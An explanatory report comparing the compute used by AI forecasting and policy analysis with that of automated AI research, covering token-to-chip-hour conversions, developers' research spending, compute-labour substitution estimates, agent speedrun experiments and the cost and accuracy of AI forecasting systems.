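# Compute needs of AI forecasting and policy analysis compared with automated AI research

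## What is being compared and how compute is counted

AI systems can forecast events and analyse policies, and they can also help design, test and train other AI systems. Both activities run on the same expensive, scarce specialised chips, so chip time used for one is unavailable for the other. Whether this matters depends on how much computing capacity, or compute, forecasting and policy analysis would need compared with automated AI research.

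In this report, "analysis work" means forecasting, strategic analysis and policy analysis by AI systems. "AI research work" means designing, testing and training AI systems, with AI agents doing some or all of the work. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search and code.

Suppose the US government proposes to stop Chinese developers from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and a ministry in another country wants to know how long the rule would delay the next Chinese models. An analysis agent looks up the draft rule, reports on who rents what, and the record of earlier chip controls. It works out how often those controls delayed a release, considers whether this case is similar, and perhaps runs a short calculation. It finishes by estimating the probability of a release by a given date with the rule and without it. Almost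 all the chip time goes into the model's own reading, reasoning and writing.

An agent testing a new training method starts in much the same way, by reading papers, reasoning about why the method might work and writing code. But reading more can't show whether the method produces better models. The agent has to train one small model with the method and another without it, compare them, and probably repeat the test at a larger size, since a method that helps small models can fail on big ones. These training runs keep the chips busy for hours or days, while the agent has almost nothing to do.

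*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes nearly the same distinction. It classes forecasting, policy development and geopolitical strategy as "understanding", and coding and AI research as "building", and notes that building usually has better empirical feedback. Getting that feedback is also the main use of compute, because it requires running experiments.

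### Tokens, chip-hours and dollars

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Running a finished model to produce output is called inference. During training, the model predicts tokens in a huge body of text, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Because of this adjustment, training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, according to *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. At the time of that analysis, OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. Training on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as 30 trillion tokens of inference, or about 300 days of OpenAI's output at that rate.

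Chips differ in power, so analysts convert whole fleets into H100-equivalents, each being the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and estimates that one million would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. A chip-hour is the amount of computing one H100-equivalent does in an hour. The conversion is rougher for inference than for training, because a chip generating text is often limited by its memory bandwidth rather than its arithmetic speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, therefore switches to memory bandwidth when estimating the compute needed to run research agents.

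To get from tokens to chip-hours to dollars takes two rates: how many tokens a chip handles per second, and what an hour of the chip costs. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, writes the conversion in a form equivalent to this:

dollars per million tokens = (price per chip-hour × 1,000,000) ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)

Real figures for both rates are rare, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a day's worth in early 2025. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek's service ran on an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That is 43,536 chip-hours for the day. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports that the system took in 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion over the same 24 hours. The service therefore handled about 18 million tokens per chip-hour. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek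 assumed for rent, a million tokens cost about 11 cents.

That average covers large differences between tokens. A server processed 73,700 tokens a second when reading and only 14,800 when writing. More than half of the input also came from a cache of text the system had already processed, and took very little compute to read again.

These rates allow a rough comparison of the two examples, using invented but hopefully realistic workloads. One run of the export-rule agent uses 500,000 tokens, most of them for reading. At DeepSeek's average, that takes about 100 seconds on one chip, or six cents of rent. The agent with the training method uses ten times as many tokens, which take 17 minutes on one chip, and then trains its two small models on 64 chips for a day each. The training takes 3,072 chip-hours, as much as 110,000 runs of the export-rule agent. A smaller test or a bigger model for the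 analysis would shrink that ratio, so the exact figure is not very important.

### Why prices are only a proxy

Most published costs of analysis work are in dollars, because the people who measure them pay developers for access to models through an API. The API price covers the hardware plus the developer's margin, which can be large. Analytics Vidhya reports that, at the list prices of DeepSeek's R1 model, the tokens from the day covered by DeepSeek's disclosure would in theory have earned $562,027, against $87,072 in chip rent. Estimating chip use from list prices would therefore have given a figure more than six times the actual amount.

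The error can also run the other way, because a rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle. Patil ran the open model Mixtral 8x7B on two H100s that together cost $13.96 an hour. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request per second and $0.87 at 25 requests per second. Each request called for 256 tokens of output, so one request a second yields about 256 tokens a second however fast the chips are. A large developer gets somewhere near the lower figure by filling its chips with other customers' requests, but a ministry that keeps a private server for sensitive material may not have enough requests to do the same.

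The cost per token also depends on how fast the replies are. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives costs for a newer DeepSeek model on Nvidia's GB300 system that range from $0.008 per million tokens, with nearly a thousand requests in progress at once, to $0.177, with about two requests in progress and much faster replies. A forecast that can wait until the morning can be run at the low end of that range. The number of tokens per chip-hour also changes as software improves. SemiAnalysis reports that after the same family of models came out, engineers raised its performance on AMD's chips more than a hundredfold in 26 days through software changes alone, though they started from a very poor base.

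A chip-hour can have several prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed rentals and $3.53 in advertised ones, while SemiAnalysis estimates that a big cloud company that owns the chip pays $1.17. Prices can also change quickly while the chip's performance stays the same. The rent of the H200, a later chip, rose 14.7% in the last full week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Chip-hours are therefore a better unit than dollars wherever somebody has measured them. Hardly anybody outside the developers has done so for the leading closed models, so comparisons involving those models have to use dollars.

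### The accounting identity

One formula covers both kinds of work:

compute = (questions × runs per question × tokens per run × compute per token) + experiments and training

A run is one complete pass of an agent over a question, from the first search to the final answer. Compute per token is the rate from the DeepSeek example, about one eighteen-millionth of a chip-hour for that model on that day. For AI research, the last term makes up most of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only a tenth going to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments and other development. For analysis, the last term is the compute used to build the forecasting tools, which is zero for anyone who uses an existing model unchanged.

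The factors in the formula's brackets multiply, so increasing several of them at once raises the total quickly. If the ministry asks about 40 outcomes of the export rule, each with and without the rule, that makes 80 questions. At 20 runs per question and 500,000 tokens per run, the commission takes 800 million tokens, or 45 chip-hours. If the ministry asked ten times as many questions, ran each one ten times as often, and used ten times as many tokens per run, the total would be 45,000 chip-hours, nearly fifteen times the two-model training test. Each of these increases is plausible for a government that takes the subject seriously.

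### Two positions

One view is that analysis needs so little compute that competition for chips hardly matters. This is more often assumed than argued in detail. Forethought observed in 2024 that delegating such work to AI could be cheaper than delegating it to people, since copying software is free. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), which describes tools for forecasting and scenario planning, says a basic scenario tool already looks feasible, partly because language models can "run many scenarios cheaply".

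Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* supports this view better. It argues that a laboratory must take chips away from experiments to run digital AI researchers, and that experiments are the bottleneck in research output. If so, AI research, unlike analysis, will always need large numbers of chips for something other than thinking.

That premise is unsettled. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated whether compute and research labour can replace each other in AI research, and two versions of its model gave opposite answers. They are substitutes in the baseline version but complements in the version that accounts for the scale of the largest current models, which means extra labour achieves little without extra compute for experiments. If labour can substitute for experiments, a developer can turn almost any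 amount of inference into research progress, so forecasting would compete with AI research for every token.

The opposing view is that good analysis needs a large budget at the scale where it would help. Forethought is a source for this view too. The same *Design sketches* warns that tools for strategic awareness "may require large inference budgets", and gives this as one reason to expect governments and companies to be the main users. Its planning tool would run hundreds of simulations for a single scenario. It also warns that, if more compute keeps improving the tools' results, the actors who can afford the best foresight will use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* says more generally that where inference drives performance, whoever has more compute gets the better system. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that automated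 research to build such tools may itself take a lot of compute.

One essay can consistently support both views, because a single scenario can take little compute while a very good answer, distilled from hundreds of scenarios, takes a lot. The two views differ on whether accuracy keeps improving with more runs and tokens. If it levels off after a few dozen runs, analysis needs little compute for any ordinary number of questions. But if every doubling improves foresight a little, and rivals are doubling too, there is no obvious point at which to stop adding compute.

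### Why anyone asks

Practical interest in the comparison comes largely from people who want to direct compute to analysis before AI research uses it up. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that some applications of AI, including forecasting, would help humanity get through the dangers that AI creates. When progress is fast, they say, a gain of a few months can decide whether a protective capability arrives before the threat it addresses. As AI takes over research and development, how fast each application advances will depend increasingly on how much compute it is given. They conclude that it could be very valuable to persuade company leaders, governments and other influential actors to make these applications among the first to receive large-scale automated research.

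Their argument is mainly about developing the tools, which belongs to the last term of the formula. They extend it to using the tools, because more inference may also improve performance. How much this extension matters depends on how much compute the analysis needs. If it needs almost none, its advocates need to ask a developer for staff and attention, and compute is a minor issue. If good analysis takes a noticeable share of the developer's chips, they are asking the developer to slow its own research.

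Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025 that by default almost all AI labour goes into making better AI and more chips. At the time, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid salaries, for policy analysis among other things. Cotra suggested that within a few years most of it might be spent on API credits or rented chips for AI systems that do the same range of work. Cotra also doubted that the models would be good at policy design by default, since developers train hardest for coding and AI research. A bigger inference budget may not help much with that.

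There seems to be no published estimate that compares the compute used for analysis with the compute used for AI research. The closest sources each cover one side. AI 2027 estimates the inference needs of research agents. Inference Magazine gives what it calls an extremely rough guess that a laboratory uses about 60% of its compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. The ministry's forecasts would be part of the 60%, along with everything else that customers buy.

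## How automated AI research uses compute

An idea for improving AI models goes through several stages before it reaches a released model, and these stages use very different amounts of compute. For example, an agent might propose a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, the widely used optimiser Muon began as an entry in the NanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

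### From an idea to a released model

The agent first reads, thinks and edits the training code, all of which is inference. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Prime Intellect had two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, search for better optimisers for about two weeks. The agents did about 10,000 training runs, which used about 14,000 chip-hours on H200s, and processed 23.9 billion tokens, including cached ones. That makes 1.4 chip-hours and 2.4 million tokens per run. At the average rate of DeepSeek's service, one chip processes 2.4 million tokens in about eight minutes, so inference took roughly a tenth as much chip time as the training runs.

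This conversion is rough. The agents' models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, may need several times as much compute per token as DeepSeek's did. But an agent that repeatedly rereads its own notes probably takes most of its tokens from the cache, which requires less compute. Even with five times the compute per token, the thinking would have taken half as much chip time as the experiments.

Experiments also accounted for most of the cost in two other speed-training projects. SkyPilot, the team behind a tool for running jobs on rented chips, gave Claude Code 16 chips for eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, most of them five minutes long. The chips cost about $260 and the agent's API use about $9. METR gave each of its agents up to $10,000 and constant access to 32 H100s, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup encouraged wasteful experiments,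 which would raise that share. But API prices include the developer's margin, so the agents' share of the chip time was probably below their 10–30% share of the cost.

A single small experiment takes little compute. The contest model that METR's agents started from trained in 86 seconds on eight H100s, or about 11 minutes of one chip's time. But confirming an improvement takes many runs, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results, and most remaining improvements are about as small as those differences. METR's agents were therefore instructed to confirm a promising change with eight runs, and METR then repeated the claimed improvements more than 40 times each. In those repeats, the gains reported by the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared.

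If the optimiser works on small models, the developer has to find out whether it also works on bigger ones. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a case at Anthropic in which nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The agents worked with models small enough to train in under two hours, and closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. When the team then tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The team suspects that the way it adapted the method was the cause. Anthropic reports only a combined cost for tokens and training, about $18,000.

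Trial runs on big models take far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. That comes to between 86 million and 396 million chip-hours. A trial at a hundredth of that size would take at least 860,000 chip-hours, about sixty times as much as Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs combined.

Experiments on reasoning or tool use often need their own training data, unlike experiments on optimisers, and developers use models to write much of it. At the speed of DeepSeek's servers, generating a trillion tokens of training text takes about 150,000 chip-hours. This is inference, like analysis work, but it counts as research compute because its purpose is to train another model. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of inference, because the model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the successful ones.

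Evaluation can take almost no compute or a great deal. A program can score an optimiser just by checking how well the trained model predicts text it has not seen, but a research agent has to do research before anyone can score it. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, tested 18 models on the speedrun in a total of 153 runs, each using eight H200s and lasting up to eight days. If the runs averaged one day each, they would have used about 29,000 chip-hours, twice what the company's earlier project took to find its improvements.

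The final training run includes the optimiser and every other change that has passed its tests. Most ideas never reach that run. The speedrun contributors METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

Some AI research doesn't need a large training run. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an early 2026 assessment, lists work whose results are easy to check: internal tools, optimised code for a precisely specified experiment, and changes to prompts or scaffolds (the programs around a model that organise its work). Research on scaffolds uses compute much as forecasting does. But Redwood Research also notes that machine-learning research at AI companies typically needs either expensive tests or good judgement about what to test.

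### What developers spend on each part

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the compute three companies used for final training runs with their total research compute.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
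| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their totals when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, since training comes before release. They then estimated how many arithmetic operations each final run took and converted these into dollars:

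cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. A run of 10²⁵ operations on H800 chips at 25% utilisation takes about 11 million chip-hours, which cost $22 million at $2 an hour. Since nobody outside the companies knows these values exactly, Denain and Wu drew them at random 50,000 times from plausible ranges, such as 15–35% utilisation for ordinary training and $1.50–$3.00 an hour. The resulting error bars are wide. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its Hailuo family of models. Without Hailuo, the share falls to 12.2%, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes Hailuo's research.

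OpenAI's total is less certain than the other two because it comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research compute. Assuming three years would raise the total to $6 billion and lower the share of final runs only slightly, to 8%.

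All these shares are measured in dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. Experiments crash, wait for one another and leave chips idle during debugging, whereas developers take great care to keep chips busy during a final run. If OpenAI's final runs achieved twice the utilisation of its other work, their 9.6% of spending would correspond to about 17% of operations. But spending is arguably the better measure of competition for chips, because a forecaster can't use a chip reserved for an experiment, even when the experiment has stalled.

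The remaining 77–90% covers experiments of all sizes, generated data, basic research and models that were never released. The companies have not published a finer breakdown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) lists the division of research spending among people, data, experiments and agent inference as one of the biggest unknowns that AI companies could resolve.

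Developers also need compute to serve their users. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on this in 2024, about a quarter of its compute bill, according to the same press reports. By 2025, compute was split roughly evenly between research and serving, according to Epoch AI. If that was still true at the end of the year, research had the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s. Inference Magazine's rough guess of 60% for serving is fairly close to Epoch AI's estimate. But the same guess assigns three times as much compute to training as to experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the one-tenth share for final training runs.

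### Whether more agents can replace experiments

In 2024, when agents did little research, most of that research compute went to things other than agents' thinking. Whether that lasts, and how directly forecasting competes with AI research for compute, depends on how well more thinking can replace experiments.

Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

research output = [α × Kᵖ + (1 − α) × Lᵖ]^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

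K is compute for experiments, L is research labour by people and agents, and α is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. They are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case output can rise only to a limit if just one of them grows.

Set K, L and output to 1 today and α to one half. Now multiply labour by 100 without adding any chips for experiments. If σ is 0.5, then p is −1. The bracket becomes half of 1 plus half of 1/100, or 0.505, and raising it to the power of −1 gives an output of 1.98. A hundred times the labour has not quite doubled output. Other values of σ give very different results:

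| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two answers correspond roughly to the top and bottom rows. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute compute for labour will buy much more compute per employee. The companies did, and the baseline version of the model gives a σ of 2.58.

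But models also grew over those years, so a test at close to full size took more and more compute. Whitfill and Wu's other version therefore counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. Those experiments got more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation got cheaper. The estimate of σ in this version falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

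Neither number is very reliable. They are based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, as one press report had suggested for OpenAI in 2024. A different but constant ratio would change little, but they warn that the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

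One estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at about 0.7, which implies that unlimited numbers of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress in AI software only about sixfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds this limit implausibly low. Factory data show the effect of having somewhat more workers per machine, but not of making the workers smarter or a thousand times more numerous. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Forethought's own guess is a σ between 0.83 and 1. With σ in that range, the table shows that a hundred times the labour gives six to ten times the output.

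A reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an essay on how much automated researchers would speed up AI progress, objected that experiments using less compute don't help if only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative. Another commenter doubted that any number of tests on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, could have produced today's reasoning models, because models that small can't learn such skills. The objection has some force, but Forethought points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen for a decade without an obvious slowdown in progress. Developers must therefore have learned a good deal from smaller tests.

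### How many agents a laboratory should run

AI research agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, so a developer has to decide how many chips to give each. Inference Magazine argues that if experiments are the bottleneck and an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, it makes sense to run no copies of the AI.

Suppose, for example, that a laboratory has 1,000 chips and its staff have more ideas than they can test. Each experiment uses ten chips for a week, so the laboratory can run 100 experiments a week, of which five succeed. If it gives 100 chips to AI agents, it can run only 90 experiments, and with equally good ideas an average of 4.5 succeed. The agents increase the number of successful experiments only if they raise the success rate from 5% to more than about 5.6%.

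That threshold is low, and agents can also meet it without having better ideas. Suppose they design tests that give the same information with 20% less compute. The remaining 900 chips can then run 112 experiments, more than before the agents were introduced. Forethought lists several ways to do this, including running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping early when a result is clear. So Inference Magazine's conclusion holds only for agents that add ideas without changing the experiments.

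The 2026 projects offer some evidence that good judgement reduces the number of experiments needed. When Prime Intellect compared the 18 models it tested after an equal number of experiments instead of equal time, the ranking hardly changed, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were still ahead. In 42 runs, agents discovered for themselves that starting two methods from the same random numbers removes much of the noise from the comparison without using more compute. Weaker models abandoned promising ideas after a single noisy test or a crash caused by their own bugs.

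To save chip time, some agents tested ideas in simulations that needed little compute. DeepSeek V4 Pro used one to drop an unpromising line of work before doing a full training run. Kimi K3 used one to find settings that looked nearly perfect, but it still needed a training run to discover that they made the real model slightly worse.

People can use compute much more efficiently than agents. The two speedrun contributors METR interviewed hold about 30% of the contest's records, and each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips to set all of theirs. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR's agents spent most of their budgets of up to $10,000 on experiments, and the two best cut training time by about 1% and 1.5%. One of them, GPT-5.5, tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to the same few settings. Agents with a human expert's judgement might therefore need far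 fewer experiments to make the same progress, although a laboratory might well use the savings to test more ideas.

How a developer should divide its chips between agents and experiments is an open question. *Slow corporations* assumes, rather than estimates, that a fifth of a future company's compute goes to running its AI researchers, compared with about a tenth in Prime Intellect's first project. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI replacing human research labour, leaves the division to future work. Cunningham and colleagues treat experiments, inference, training compute and data as separate possible bottlenecks. Two of the co-authors, who work at METR, say in a note on their paper that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming.

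### How far Anthropic has automated its research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that an AI model roughly quadrupled a person's output. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower.

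Claude is strongest at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so these results don't imply that a real training run would become 52 times faster.

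The evidence that models can choose what to do next is weaker. Favaro and Clark collected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly, and asked models for the next step without showing them what happened afterwards. Another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. People at Anthropic still choose the problems, decide which results to trust and judge when an approach is a dead end.

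As AI systems automate more of AI research, its pace depends less on human time and more on compute. Favaro and Clark write that running an experiment now takes "almost nothing in human time", though it still requires chips. They expect that if AI systems take over the rest of the research, its pace will depend entirely on the supply of compute and how efficiently the systems use it. Anthropic already has far more new ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue.

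## What one AI forecast costs and how accurate it is

AI forecasting systems differ in how much they read and write, but most of them work through similar steps.

### From question to probability

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one such system and how it handled a 2025 question about whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would show the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July. President Trump had signed an order renaming the Gulf of Mexico.

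The system first has to parse the question, which comes with criteria for what counts as a yes and often links to the pages that will determine the answer. It also chooses tools to suit the question. It offers the model a price history for a question about a share price, and web search and a tool that fetches pages for a question about WorldAtlas.

The main model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then looks for evidence in up to ten steps, which take between one and eight minutes in total. At each step it takes one action, such as a search, and gets up to ten results as short excerpts. It picks the promising ones, and a smaller model, Gemini Flash, reads the full pages and summarises whatever is relevant to the question. The main model also keeps a running note of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open.

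In one run on the WorldAtlas question, the model started at 50% and dropped to 5% after its first search, because attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after it found the order and saw that Google Maps had already changed its label. The next six steps found nothing useful. Then the model found that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which sites like this take years to update, and it submitted a forecast of 28%. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time.

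Four other runs on the same question did not include the point about fixed images. Because runs can differ this much, Murphy's system does five per question and averages their probabilities. Murphy also tried having a final model read the reasoning from all five runs and choose an answer, but this did worse than the average.

Some systems finish by recalibrating the result, to correct a habit of being too confident or too cautious. A common method, Platt scaling, works on the logarithm of the odds:

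log(new odds) = a × log(old odds) + b

The developer fits a and b to past forecasts with known outcomes. With a = 0.7 and b = 0, a forecast of 80% becomes 73%. Averaging and recalibration are simple arithmetic, so they take practically no compute. Murphy found no clear gain from recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Metaculus, a forecasting website that holds tournaments for bots, enters some basic bots of its own. They get articles from a news service, then use a single prompt to have a model give the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario for each answer and a probability. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, was more elaborate. It ran several research services in parallel and combined multiple forecasts.

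*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the model one item of evidence at a time, rather than all of it at once as most systems do, and has it estimate how strongly each item supports each outcome. A formula then combines these estimates with a base rate. For example, a base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Two independent reports that are each twice as likely to appear if the event is going to happen raise the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. With the same evidence, this method improved most measures of accuracy. It takes more calls to the model, but each call includes much less text.

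### Where the tokens go

Murphy's system used 50–100 million tokens over five trials, apparently on the full test set of 400 questions, or 25,000–50,000 tokens per run. A finished forecast takes five runs, or 125,000–250,000 tokens. Murphy estimates the total cost at about $230, or 58 cents per forecast, at Gemini's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

A bill of $230 implies that the model read roughly 74% to 97% of the tokens and wrote the rest. It wrote 13 million if the total was 50 million, but only 3 million if the total was 100 million. The share it read was more likely in the lower part of that range, because Murphy says that written tokens accounted for most of the cost, which is possible only if the total was below about 67 million.

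Much of this reading is repeated, because the model keeps no memory between calls and the program resends the whole history at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 45,000 tokens of history over ten calls, of which only 9,000 are new. Murphy also tried sending just the original question, the latest note and the latest result. On the 92 questions that both versions completed, the shorter version scored 2.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. That difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the extra reading helped.

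At the reading and writing speeds of DeepSeek's servers, a system that reads four tokens for every one it writes still spends slightly more than half its chip time writing.

Murphy's token count probably excludes the smaller model that summarises pages, because the bill uses only the main model's price. The smaller model also checked every search result for information from after the forecast date, because Murphy was testing the system on past events. A live forecast doesn't need that check, but it does need the summaries. Summarising 30 pages of 2,000 words each would add about 80,000 tokens to a run, more than the main model's own count, though at a much lower price per token.

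Processing 250,000 tokens takes about 50 seconds on one chip at the average rate of DeepSeek's service, which had a similar mix of input and output tokens. If the summaries add 400,000 tokens over the five runs, and every token takes five times as much compute as DeepSeek's did, the forecast takes about 11 minutes on one chip. One training run of the small contest model that METR's research agents started from took about as much chip time.

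### What people pay

Metaculus bot makers report similar costs. In the site's fall 2025 survey, the top 15 prize winners spent about $1.40 per question, and the bottom half of the winners about $0.50. Prize winners typically made about 28 model calls per question, for research, forecasting, criticism and combining the results. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, the spring 2026 survey, found a weak link between higher spending and better scores that was not statistically significant.

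Commercial forecasts can cost more. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch about a new philanthropic project against respiratory infections, specifically whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system sent out subagents to research different parts of the question and gave a probability of 7%. The forecast took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8.

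At Murphy's average of $2.30 to $4.60 per million tokens, $8 would pay for 1.7 to 3.5 million tokens, or 8,000 to 16,000 for each source, though this conversion involves some guesswork. Chip rental prices give a firmer limit, since $8 rents an H100 for just under three hours at October's rate of $2.74 an hour. Unless FutureSearch sells at a loss or gets its chips much more cheaply, the forecast used less chip time than that, and probably far less. Two of Prime Intellect's small training runs took about three chip-hours.

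| Forecast | Cost per question | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus bots, bottom half of prize winners, fall 2025 | $0.50 | Bot makers' own estimates |
| Murphy's system, 2026 | $0.58 | Five runs, apparently main model only |
| Metaculus bots, top 15 prize winners, fall 2025 | $1.40 | Bot makers' own estimates |
| FutureSearch, mid-2026 | $8 | Price to the customer |
| Top human forecasters | Tens of thousands of dollars | Days of work |

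*AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a top human prediction can cost $10,000, which means many human forecasts will cost less. That amount would buy 1,250 forecasts from FutureSearch or about 17,000 from Murphy's system.

That comparison slightly favors the AI systems, because their prices are for a single answer on a single day, while a human team usually discusses a question and updates its forecast as news comes in. But a new $8 forecast every day for three months would still cost only about $720.

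Smaller models could lower the cost further. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) reports that the company's Foresight-v3 model runs on a single chip and ranked fourth on ForecastBench, a leading test of AI forecasting.

### Parity on ForecastBench

Cheap forecasts are useful only if they are accurate. Their accuracy is usually compared with that of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench collects probabilities for future events and scores them once the outcomes are known. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices and temperatures.

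The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

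Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on them and gets forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and gives the final answer. The system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like judgement than questions about data series, where looking up numbers and working out base rates helps a lot.

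A high p-value can't prove that two forecasters are equally good, and the Institute describes the results only as more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It also notes that the comparison is limited because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate statistically from those to later questions.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. Its main objection in *Not So Fast* is that the benchmark compares improving AI systems with forecasts from July 2024, which superforecasters made largely alone and hardly updated. Good Judgment cites research in which teams consistently beat individuals.

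The objection is reasonable but probably exaggerates the handicap. The benchmark uses the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, which has some of the benefits of a team, though not the discussion. The AI systems also forecast each question without months of updating.

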